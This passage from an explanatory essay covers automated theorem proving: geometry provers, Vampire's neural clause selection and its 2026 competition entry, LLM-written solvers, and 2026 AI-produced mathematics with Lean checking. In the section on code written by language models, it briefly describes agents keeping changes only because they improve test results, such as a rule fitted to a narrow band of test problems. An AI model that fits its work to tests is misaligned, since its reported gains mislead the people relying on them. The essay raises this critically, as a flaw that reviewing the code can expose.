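Switching engines while keeping the same rules changed the number of problems solved by up to 39, whereas replacing the rules with a trained model on the same engine added at most eight. The model did relatively better on IMO-30, where it solved 28 or 29 problems and the rules solved 26.

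Zhu and colleagues warn that the two kinds of search can't be compared directly. The rules had 8,192 runs of the engine, while the model could make up to 65,536 proposals and had eight graphics processors available. More runs might help the rules close the remaining gap, though going from 2,048 to 8,192 gained them only six problems. The engine comparison has a weakness too, because Google published only a Python version of AlphaGeometry2's engine and each problem had a one-hour limit.

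Zhu and colleagues also report that the original AlphaGeometry solved 112 problems, compared with the 177 that Duan and colleagues measured. The time limit may explain the difference. In an hour, 64 cores can complete only about 5,400 runs of the slow engine, so most of a search planned for 65,536 proposals may never have run. A score for AlphaGeometry on these problems therefore means little without the time limit and hardware used.

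On another set of 225 olympiad problems, TongGeometry's engine solved 101 without adding any extra points, almost as many as the complete AlphaGeometry, which solved 102. With its language models suggesting points, TongGeometry solved 183. Zhang and colleagues did not test the engine with written rules for adding points, so it is unknown how many of the 82 additional problems a method like HAGeo's would have solved.

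If Sutton's argument applies here, the learned systems should pull further ahead as computation grows, but so far the evidence for this is weak. A single AlphaGeometry2 search stopped improving at 128 parallel lines of search, and Zhu and colleagues found only marginal gains above their standard amount of computation. HAGeo's score rose from 263 to 287 with four times as many attempts. But AlphaGeometry2 did improve from 38 to 42 of the 50 IMO problems when it combined several searches with different models.

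### Comparisons that are still missing

HAGeo has no published score on those 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2 has none on HAGeo-409, and outsiders can't test it there because Google has not released its models. IMO-30 is the only test set on which both have published scores. The full AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30 problems, while HAGeo and a single AlphaGeometry2 search each solve 28.

Newer learned systems have moved slightly further ahead on the 50 problems. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a language model that proposes intermediate claims as well as points and learns from the engine's output. They trained it on only 13,000 examples. It solved 44 problems, with up to 256 attempts per problem and 200 exchanges with the engine per attempt. Most of the problems it failed to solve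 require calculations that the engine cannot do, so choosing better points would not have helped.

Adding a trained model does not guarantee a high score. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li and colleagues added a small model, trained on 100,000 problems, to their engine and raised its score on IMO-30 from 16 to 22. Two general language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each raised it only to 17. All three results are below the 25 that Duan and colleagues got from random points, but the engines differ, and Li and colleagues did not test random points or HAGeo's rules on their engine.

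General language models have since learned to solve olympiad geometry problems without an engine, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes. The systems from Google and OpenAI that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO also solved its geometry problem. HAGeo solved it in less than 20 seconds without a graphics processor.

Geometry provers are scored only on problems that their languages can express. AlphaGeometry's language covers 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2's covers 88%. The rest include inequalities, solid geometry and figures with an unspecified number of points. Duan and colleagues filtered HAGeo-409 similarly. They started with more than 2,000 contest problems and could express about half, after correcting many translations by hand. A model that works in ordinary language can attempt the excluded problems, but HAGeo cannot.

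### A readable proof with a gap

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 includes an invalid proof. Duan and colleagues found an error in step 9 of its solution to Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO, so they give its score as 24.

The step is an angle chase like the one with two circles. It starts from two pairs of equal angles, which give these equations between directions:

- AM − PO = NM − NO
- AZ − DO = NE − NO

The engine derived AM − PO = AZ − DO from these. The left sides are equal only if the right sides are, and this requires NM and NE to have the same direction, so M, N and E would have to lie on one line, which the proof had not established.

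Duan and colleagues suspect an implementation error. The proof's readability let them find it but did not prevent it. Trinh and colleagues had asked a coach of the US olympiad team to grade AlphaGeometry's solutions only for the 2000 and 2015 contests.

The mistake came from a specified engine, not from the neural network, which only proposes points. HAGeo's engine could make a similar mistake, so an IMO gold medallist checked its proofs for IMO-30. Checking hundreds of proofs for HAGeo-409 in the same way would take far longer.

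In these provers, the engine that finds a proof is also the only program that checks it. Li and colleagues suggest rebuilding their engine's language on top of Lean, whose kernel could then check geometry proofs as well.

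## 2025 and 2026: learning enters the strongest symbolic prover

Vampire's developers have tested different guidance on the same engine, the kind of experiment that is missing in geometry. Since 2025 they have been able to replace Vampire's ordinary clause selection with a trained network without changing the rest of the program. In July 2026 they entered a version with such networks in the yearly competition.

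### How the network scores a clause

By default, Vampire alternates between selecting the oldest clause and the lightest one. Suda replaced this with a single queue, sorted by a score that a network computes for each clause. A clause's score never changes during a run, so Vampire can keep the queue sorted by score as easily as by weight.

A graph network like ENIGMA's reads the problem once, before the search starts, and gives every symbol and every starting clause a list of 32 numbers. Running this network again for each batch of new clauses would be slow, so two smaller networks take over during the search:

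- One extends the idea of weight. Weight counts symbols, whereas this network combines their lists from the inside out. For L(t(a)), it combines the lists for t and a into one for t(a), and then combines that with the list for L.
- The other extends the idea of age. Like Suda's 2021 network, it computes a clause's list from its parents and the inference rule that produced it.

The first of these networks uses the same list for every variable, so it can't distinguish r(x, y) from r(y, x).

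The last step joins the two lists, w and a, to a list s of 12 simple features. These include the clause's ordinary age and weight and whether it descends from the conjecture. The formula is:

h = max(0, W·[w, a, s] + b)

score = v·h

The joined list has 76 numbers. Each row of the table W holds 76 coefficients and produces one weighted sum. The formula adds a constant from b to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. This gives 256 numbers, and the score is their weighted sum, with coefficients from v. Training determines W, b and v, along with the numbers inside the other networks.

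Here is a tiny version for the problem about Ada, in which w, a and s are single numbers and h has only two parts:

h₁ = max(0, w + s)

h₂ = max(0, a − w)

score = h₁ − h₂

In this example, the prover has picked the oldest clause for three turns, and three clauses are waiting. The values of w and a below are invented, and s is 1 if the clause comes from the conjecture.

| Clause | w | a | s | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Share | Change wanted |
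|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬P(a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.705 | −0.205 |
| P(a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.259 | +0.241 |
| L(t(a)) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.035 | −0.035 |

Vampire selects the highest-scoring clause, ¬P(a), and derives ¬L(a) from it. It then completes the proof by selecting either P(a) or ¬L(a), whichever scores higher. It never selects the clause about Ada's teacher.

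The last two columns are for training. A clause's share is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values over all the waiting clauses. A clause that scores one point more than another has a share about 2.7 times as large. Training aims to divide the shares equally among the clauses that ended up in the proof and give the others zero. Two of the three clauses here are in the proof, so each of those two has a target of one half. The last column is the target minus the current share. P(a) should score higher, L(t(a)) should score lower, and ¬P(a) should score slightly lower because its share is already more than half.

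The training program makes this comparison for every selection in every successful search. This method also learns from clauses that the prover has not yet selected, whereas ENIGMA learned only from clauses that E had selected. The first training examples come from Vampire's ordinary runs and later ones from guided runs, in a cycle like ENIGMA's.

### Better choices at a higher price

Suda trained the network on 15,000 first-order problems from TPTP and tested it on the other 4,477, with about ten seconds for each problem. After 24 rounds of training, Vampire solved 54.5% of the test problems, 17.8% more than with its default strategy. Another version gained 20%. It attempted each training problem five times per round, with the formulas in a different order each time, to collect more examples. It was also supposed to give extra weight to problems the prover had only recently begun to solve,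 but Chvalovský and colleagues later found that a bug had kept these weights from affecting the training.

The network chooses clauses much better than the default strategy does. On problems that both versions solved, the guided one selected 5.5 times fewer clauses on average, and it selected more in only 7.2% of cases. But the networks used more than a third of the computation in a typical failed run, and guided runs solved nothing in roughly the first third of a second because the network was still starting up. Even so, adding the network helped the default strategy much more than adding AVATAR did.

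Suda also tested simpler versions of the network. Removing any one of the final step's three inputs (the extended weight, the extended age and the 12 simple features) did little harm, but with only one of them, the network barely improved on the default strategy. This is discouraging for readable learned models. A formula using only the 12 simple features would be easy to read, but even a network with 256 intermediate numbers gained little from those features alone.

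### Four collections of problems

Chvalovský and colleagues trained networks on TPTP and on problems from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Rocq. The Rocq problems came from CoqHammer. Each network started from Vampire's default strategy, and each problem had a limit of 32 billion processor instructions, or about 12 seconds.

| Collection | Default, on unseen problems | With the network | Gain on unseen problems | Gain on training problems |
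|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | – | – | – | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 1,543 of 5,000 | 3,101 of 5,000 | 101.0% | 113.4% |
| Isabelle | 2,178 of 5,000 | 2,715 of 5,000 | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| CoqHammer | 399 of 5,000 | 772 of 5,000 | 93.5% | 248.3% |

The percentage gains depend heavily on how well the default strategy did. On CoqHammer, the 93.5% gain amounts to only 7.5% of the test problems, while on Isabelle a 24.7% gain amounts to 10.7%. On Mizar, one guided strategy proved 62% of the theorems in about 12 seconds when given the facts from the human proofs. The strongest version of ENIGMA needed two minutes to prove 60%, though on different computers.

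The large drop between training and test problems on CoqHammer may be due to a stricter test. The CoqHammer test problems came from separate Rocq packages, so the network had seen no closely related theorems. The Mizar and Isabelle test problems were chosen at random, so a test theorem could come from the same article as a training one.

### Networks that fail away from home

The researchers then tried each network on the other three collections. As a network improved on its own collection, it got worse on the others, until Vampire did better on them without a network. The one apparent exception was the network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems, but TPTP contains 1,840 problems exported from Mizar. When the researchers retrained without these problems, the new network also fell below the default strategy.

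This surprised them, because people have been adding problems to TPTP from many sources for decades. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with the way each collection writes its problems. Automated provers often have no built-in types, such as "number" or "person", so a translation has to express them in some other way. Suppose "logicians are patient" should apply only to people. The Mizar translation puts types in separate conditions:

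¬person(x) ∨ ¬L(x) ∨ P(x)

The Isabelle translation attaches a label to each expression instead, along these lines:

¬L(person(x)) ∨ P(person(x))

These clauses express the same fact, but the first has an extra part and the second has deeper expressions. A network that has learned to ignore one kind of clutter may still handle the other poorly.

In one of the searches Chvalovský and colleagues examined, the network trained on TPTP found a proof after about 160 selections. It put the last clause needed for the proof at the front of the queue, while the network trained on CoqHammer would have put that clause at about position 8,000.

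Another example shows that the notation isn't the whole explanation. TPTP has two versions of one Mizar theorem, one with only the facts its human proof needed and one with everything before it in the library. The Mizar network, trained only on problems of the first type, solved the first version in 338 selections and failed on the second.

A single network can still handle all four collections if it trains on all of them. The researchers combined 75,500 training problems and trained a network of the same size as the four specialized ones for 17 days. It solved 100.0% as many problems as the specialized network on TPTP, 99.4% on Mizar, 101.4% on Isabelle and 95.3% on CoqHammer. Limited size therefore did not stop the earlier networks from working on other collections. The researchers think the graph network probably recognizes the kind of problem and adjusts the scores to match. If so, the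 combined network might do no better than the specialized ones on a fifth collection, but the researchers did not test this.

Tuned settings don't always transfer either. The researchers searched for the best plain strategy for each collection. The ones for TPTP and Mizar did worse than the default on Isabelle and CoqHammer problems, and vice versa. But a person can see what the strategies in each pair have in common. The TPTP and Mizar strategies both use the goal-oriented technique that Vampire borrowed from Twee. The Isabelle and CoqHammer strategies both leave definitions in place instead of substituting them into the problem beforehand. They also strongly favour old clauses, selecting 16 (Isabelle) and four (CoqHammer) by age for each one selected by weight. Someone with a new collection could start by changing these settings one at a time, but would find no such starting point in a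 network's numbers.

### What the network can replace

Chvalovský and colleagues removed the ordering restrictions of the superposition calculus to find out whether a network could make up for them. The table shows the share of TPTP problems solved:

| Rules | Ordinary clause selection | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| With ordering restrictions | 55.3% | 70.3% |
| Without them | 40.4% | 61.3% |

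With a network, the unrestricted version beat Vampire's default strategy. Decades of work on orderings therefore gained less on these problems than a day or two of training. But the two improvements mostly add up. The restrictions are still worth nine percentage points when a network selects the clauses, compared with 15 when it doesn't. The best result needs both, so people who design calculi haven't lost their jobs to the network yet. (The networks had trained on these same problems, so all the results in the right-hand column are somewhat flattering.)

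The network overlaps more with another hand-built advantage, the portfolio. The researchers built five plain strategies that complement each other, trained a network for each, and counted how many of the 15,500 TPTP problems they solved:

| Strategy | Plain | With its own network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,265 | 11,264 |
| 2 | 8,395 | 10,839 |
| 3 | 8,999 | 10,675 |
| 4 | 5,936 | 7,118 |
| 5 | 8,078 | 10,533 |
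| All five together | 10,719 | 12,207 |

The first strategy with its network solved more problems than all five strategies combined did without networks, and took a fifth of the time. Adding the other four strategies to the first increased the number of problems solved by 15.7% without networks, but by only 8.4% with them.

One reason is that strategies often differ in how they select clauses, and the network overrides those settings. Differences in other settings still matter. The fourth strategy is the weakest by itself, but it is the only one that uses SInE to discard axioms, and its guided version solved 338 problems that the guided versions of the first three missed.

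### Twenty days of strategy search

Vampire normally runs dozens of strategies or more, so a test with five is incomplete. Chvalovský and colleagues therefore searched for more on two servers for 20 days each, using the same method as Spider. They used one server to search for plain strategies and the other for strategies with networks.

| Strategies | Number found | Problems solved, out of 15,500 |
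|---|---|---|
| Plain | 569 | 12,720 |
| With networks | 244 | 13,195 |
| Both | 813 | 13,247 |

They then arranged the strategies into schedules. At the usual limit of about 12 seconds, a schedule that could use both kinds solved 76.1% of the problems and a plain schedule solved 67.8%, so the combined schedule solved 12.2% more problems. When both schedules ran to the end, it solved only 4.1% more. The combined schedule takes roughly half an hour to finish on one processor core, and the plain one takes about a quarter longer.

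These figures suggest that the network mainly makes Vampire faster. Plain strategies eventually solved 96% of the problems that the guided ones solved. The learned system's lead shrinks as the running time grows, so a user who can wait half an hour gains much less from the network than one who wants an answer in 12 seconds. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Sutton's argument.

But the 4.1% gain may understate how much the guided strategies improve on the plain ones, because both can solve most of the collection, which leaves the total little room to grow. The guided strategies solved 527 of the 2,780 problems that the plain ones left unsolved, or 19%. The plain strategies solved only 52 problems that the guided ones missed.

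In a longer training session, with 39 seconds per problem, Suda's guided prover also solved 130 problems that TPTP rated as unsolved by any current system. For 49 of these, TPTP had no record of any prover ever succeeding. The default strategy solved only two problems with that rating, each in one of five attempts.

The guided search had two advantages in the 20-day comparison. It started with networks that had each taken a day or more to train, which did not count towards the 20 days, and those networks had trained on proofs of many of the same problems. But guided strategies take longer to test, so the guided server found fewer than half as many strategies as the other server and might have gained more from extra time.

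A prover's speed is also hard to separate from the range of problems it can solve when the search grows exponentially. If plain Vampire would need a century to find a proof and guided Vampire finds it in a minute, in theory they differ only in speed, but in practice only guided Vampire can solve the problem. On TPTP, most of the benefit is still ordinary speed. The 527 extra problems solved are a smaller benefit, but better evidence that learning lets a symbolic prover do something new.

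### The competition of July 2026

Twenty-three systems took part in CASC-J13 in Lisbon on July 27, 2026. According to Sutcliffe, it had four divisions: higher-order theorems, first-order theorems, false first-order statements and equations. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire won all four "by a wide margin", but gives no scores.

Vampire 5.0 won every division in 2025 without the networks, so the new version's wins in every division don't show that the networks helped. Comparing the new version, 5.0.1, directly with Vampire 5.0 is a better test. Vampire 5.0 ran again, unranked, in the theorem and equation divisions, so 5.0.1 could win those without beating it. Vampire 5.0 had itself won the first-order division in 2025 without beating its predecessor. Even a clear lead for 5.0.1 would be hard to attribute to the networks, because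 its developers had also rebuilt much of its support for higher-order logic.

Vampire 5.0.1 showed no sign of a dramatic improvement when Olivier Roland, who entered a prover called mrs, ran it on his own computer with problems like those of 2025. It solved 443 of 500 first-order problems and 243 of 300 equations, compared with 455 and 263 for Vampire 5.0 in the official competition. The conditions were different, so the lower scores don't mean that Vampire got worse.

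A log from TPTP (2026) shows how Vampire used its networks on one first-order problem, with a limit of 180 seconds and seven processor cores. Vampire started seven strategies at once. Four used no networks, and each stopped within a twentieth of a second. The other three used networks and were allowed to run for roughly 45 seconds each. Only eight of the first 33 strategies in the log used networks, but those eight were allotted about 98% of the total processor instructions.

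This division of labour makes sense because short strategies without a network can solve an easy problem before a network has loaded. The networks then guide the long searches. If other problems had similar schedules, the strongest automated prover now does most of its hard searching under learned guidance.

The rest of each strategy is still readable. One of the three long strategies combines a network with SInE and Wos's set-of-support restriction. A reader can tell from the log which network was selecting clauses, but not why it selected a particular one.

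Vampire's developers trained the networks on TPTP, the library that supplies the competition problems, as the rules allow. They state that during training the networks also improved on the baseline on held-out test problems, though by less than on the training problems. Some of the advantage in the competition may therefore come from familiarity with TPTP, as it can for strategies that people tune on the same library.

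### Learning that a person can read

Vampire 5.0.1 was the only entrant whose description mentions neural guidance, but others used simpler kinds of learning. Jeff Machado entered a new version of Prover9 that uses a decision tree to choose among 96 strategies. The tree's 147 nodes consist of 73 questions and 74 possible outcomes. The questions cover general features of the problem, such as how many clauses it has and whether it contains equations. A person can find out why Prover9 tried a particular strategy first by following one path through the tree.

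The tree orders the strategies but doesn't select clauses. Each strategy searches by hand-set rules, and Machado left the underlying inference methods as McCune had designed them. In Machado's own tests, the new version solved about a third more problems than the 2009 version. It also uses eight cores and SInE, so the gain can't all be due to the tree.

Drodi's learned model selects clauses using a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between clauses that were useful in earlier proofs and clauses that were not. In its simplest form, the model has one coefficient for each feature, and a clause's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

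One of Drodi's features is a symbol's distance from the conjecture, measured by how many rounds SInE takes to reach it. In the problem about Ada, "Ada" and "patient" appear in the conjecture, so their distance is zero. "Logician" first appears in the first axioms SInE selects, so its distance is one, and SInE never reaches "teacher". A model that rewards short distances would therefore rank P(a) above L(t(a)), for a reason that is easy to state. Suda's network also doesn't use symbol names, but it depends on first running a graph network that nobody can interpret.

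Oscar Contreras, Drodi's developer, expected the 2026 version to do better than the last one but probably not to move up the ranking. Machado expected Prover9 to remain well behind the leading provers. Neither result would show how good readable learning can be, because both provers also have weaker engines than Vampire. A fairer test would put Drodi's model inside Vampire and compare it with the network. The closest test so far used 12 simple features and got poor results, but those features include much less information about individual symbols than Drodi's do.

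### Programs written by language models

A language model can also improve a prover by writing or editing its code, which then runs the search without the model. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, did this with SAT solvers. In their system, SATLUTION, language-model agents edit the code of entire solvers, test the new versions for correctness and speed, and build on the best ones. The agents started with solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, and in the researchers' tests, the resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition.

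VIP, an entrant in CASC-J13 from the University of Montpellier, is a more modest example. Its developers wrote it quickly with extensive help from language models. It runs a given-clause loop with familiar parts, including SInE, a form of AVATAR, and queues based on age and weight, and it gives each strategy a fixed fraction of the time. The developers did not expect it to match Vampire or E, so it is evidence that language models can help build a working prover quickly, but not that they can build a leading one.

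When these programs run, every choice follows a written rule. The reason VIP selected a particular clause can be found in its source code, as it can for E or Prover9. By that standard they are specified search, even though a trained model wrote some of the rules. Nobody can read the reasons inside the model that wrote the code, just as nobody can read a human programmer's mind.

Whether anyone reads the code is a harder question. A SAT solver can have tens of thousands of lines, and agents can change them faster than a person can follow. Agents may also keep a change only because it improved the test results. People do this too, as Heule and colleagues did with the constants in their splitter, but they had only three to explain, and an automated process could add hundreds.

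Overfitting is still easier to detect in code than in a network. Suppose an agent adds a rule that restarts the solver more often when a formula has between 4,000 and 4,100 variables. A reader would immediately suspect that the rule was fitted to a few test problems, and could check by deleting it and rerunning the tests. A network could have the same flaw spread over thousands of its coefficients, and deleting any one of them would not reveal it.

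Code from a language model therefore counts as transparent only if it is short and orderly enough for someone to check this way. Whether a SAT solver's answers are correct is a separate question, which certificates can settle no matter who or what wrote the solver.

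## 2026: research mathematics by language models with formal checking

While Vampire's developers were adding networks to a symbolic prover, general language models moved from contest problems to research mathematics. In an early test called First Proof, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work whose answers they had not yet published. They gave everyone a week, then released their solutions without grading anyone's attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and says that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review. The organizers ran a second, graded round between March and June.

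Models soon went beyond First Proof and began to settle questions that nobody had answered. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and other people had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of a model called Astra, including answers to two questions from Paul Erdős. The model produced the arguments, and people helped write the manuscripts and the Lean versions. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

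### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for deciding whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that the speed can grow without limit. In the paper's example, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and a vortex spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up, while the total energy stays finite.

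The approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved. By 2023 they had made a fluid without friction blow up this way, but the force they needed was no longer smooth once they combined all the layers.

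A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each layer adds a ripple to the force, with four times as many waves as the layer before. A ripple's steepness is roughly its height times its number of waves:

| Layer | Waves | Height, halving each time | Steepness | Height, shrinking faster | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 | 1 |
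| 3 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/512 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 1/65,536 | 1/256 |

In the first version, the heights add up to no more than 1, but the steepness grows forever, so the total force is not smooth. In the second version, layer n has height 1/2^(n²), and the steepness soon becomes negligible. It is hard to make the force shrink this quickly while the fluid's speed still grows without limit. In OpenAI's solution, the terms that describe the motion become very large but almost cancel, and the force is the small remainder.

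OpenAI set groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, about a fluid with no friction or outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

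OpenAI's staff therefore steered the search much as McCune steered EQP, by watching the results and changing what the program worked on. But nobody could follow the search itself. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Reading those tokens at five a second, day and night, would take more than 800 years.

Credit for the result is disputed. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

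Terence Tao's September 2026 blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* reported that it was widely expected that mathematicians could eventually do without the outside force. OpenAI's agents did this only for the frictionless fluid.

### 372 results in one day

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. A single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release and gave these figures, with the approximate numbers worked out here from their percentages:

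| | Problems | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | about 4,000 | – |
| Resolved or advanced | 372 | 100% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |

Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including them raises the price per result to between about $1,000 and $11,000.

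The most surprising result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none in the strip to the left of 1/8. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this paper, so the work probably took much longer than three hours.

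The theorem shows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new bound allows an error of about 10²¹. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to about 10¹². Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered even the weaker result "complete science fiction".

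A proof of the full hypothesis came six weeks later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates it to November 20 and credits Alpöge, working with internal Claude models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, a Lean version followed around the start of December, and people had checked it within 48 hours. The Clay Institute had not decided who should get the prize, because its rules predate AI.

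### Counting the solved problems

Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of famous results could be misleading. To try to avoid this bias, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved and when. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

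Counting mentions may make earlier decades look less productive than they were. A problem that stays open for decades keeps collecting mentions, while one solved in 1995 may have dropped out of discussion before it could reach the top 100. This bias could explain part of the contrast, but hardly the difference between 32 solutions in half a year and the earlier record of four in a full year. The 32 solutions also include work by people with heavy AI assistance, so the figure measures the combined output of models and mathematicians.

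djbinder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release, 21%, is about the same.

This matters for specified search, which is often very good at finding counterexamples. Vampire refuted nearly 14 million implications in the Equational Theories Project, mostly with small finite tables. About four-fifths of the new results are not counterexamples, and the counterexamples can be as hard as any proof. A fast hand-written search might have found most of the new results if they had been small finite counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes vortex refutes the general claim that smooth flows always stay smooth, but verifying it requires a proof that the flow has the required properties, which a finite table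 can't provide.

### Results with and without a checked proof

Only 42% of the 372 problems in the October release came with a complete Lean proof, so human readers had to check the results on the other 58%. OpenAI warned in its notes that results without a formal version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two used a construction from it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10 it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

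Three papers out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors found in the first few days. Some results in the release also depend on others. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new theorems from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by October 10. An error in either theorem could invalidate the proof.

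A reader can trust a Lean proof without following it, as long as the formal statement means what it should. This is easy to check for the result about the zeta function, because the statement takes nine lines and uses the definition already in Lean's library. Other people have also rerun the proof. A reader needs the remaining 199 pages only to understand why the theorem is true.

Many mathematicians want to understand the proofs. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine, though by August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects people to find all sorts of uses for the October results if they come to understand the ideas, and considers this a reason to keep human understanding central. Lean cannot help much with understanding the ideas, and the record of the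 search cannot either, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, with a compressed summary of the model's attempts at each.

### What specified search contributed

No automated prover or SAT solver working alone produced any of the results above, or any other result in 2026 that drew comparable attention. Suda's guided Vampire solved 49 TPTP problems that had no recorded solution, but a neural network selected the clauses, and the problems are far less famous.

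The learned systems may still have used specified search for part of their work. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code, so they could have called a SAT solver or an algebra program. Outsiders cannot tell how often they did, because no full record of their work is available.

Lean's own automation must have contributed too, since proofs in Lean normally rely on tactics such as simp and linarith. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the large 2026 proofs these tactics completed. The result would depend on whether we count lines written or logical steps. In GPT-f's proof that ab is at most 1, for example, the model wrote every line, but the tactic nlinarith carried out almost all the logical steps.

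A more informative experiment would take the lemmas from one of these proofs and give each to a hammer, along with everything proved before it. If the hammer could prove, say, 70% of them, a transparent program could do most of the work, and the learned system would have contributed mainly the definitions, the choice of lemmas and the proofs of the hardest 30%.

Earlier computer methods also helped mathematicians understand the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder and found a likely blowup. They then proved it by calculating limits on every possible numerical error, as Quanta Magazine describes. A person can inspect such a proof step by step. Similar techniques became the main approach for a decade, and the results changed many experts' minds about whether fluids could blow up. The solution, however, came from the approach of Córdoba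 and Martínez-Zoroa, which doesn't use computers.

Some open problems still look well suited to specified search. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI's collection of problems with program-checkable solutions included finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square table of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 2. A computer can quickly check a proposed table of order 668 by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The problem has a natural encoding for a SAT solver, with one variable for each of the 446,224 entries, but the number of possible tables has more than 134,000 digits. Mathematicians would first have to find enough structure to reduce the search, as they did for Keller's conjecture.

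### Definitions, lemmas and the literature

Most research problems do not come in a form that a prover can start from. One example is the question of whether a single algorithm could correctly determine, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. A solution is easy to find for an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, where x = 3 and y = 5 works. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine whether a solution exists for every equation when the solutions must be whole numbers.

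That result would carry over to fractions if some equation could pick out the whole numbers among them. Equations can express other properties this way. For example, a fraction x is zero or positive exactly when there are fractions a, b, c and d with x = a² + b² + c² + d². But nobody had found such an equation for "x is a whole number". According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model solved the problem without defining the whole numbers.

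Saturation could not have changed the plan like this, because its starting clauses would already have fixed one way of describing the problem. A person or a model has to decide which objects to introduce and which theorems about them are worth proving. In the SAT results, people made those decisions before the solver started.

Long proofs also need intermediate goals. If a search has ten choices at each step and the proof takes 12 steps, trying every path takes up to 10¹² attempts. If someone supplies three statements that divide the proof into four parts of three steps each, the search takes at most 4 × 10³, or 4,000, attempts. This reduction depends on having the right statements. A 199-page proof needs a great many of them, and an automated prover has no good way to find them.

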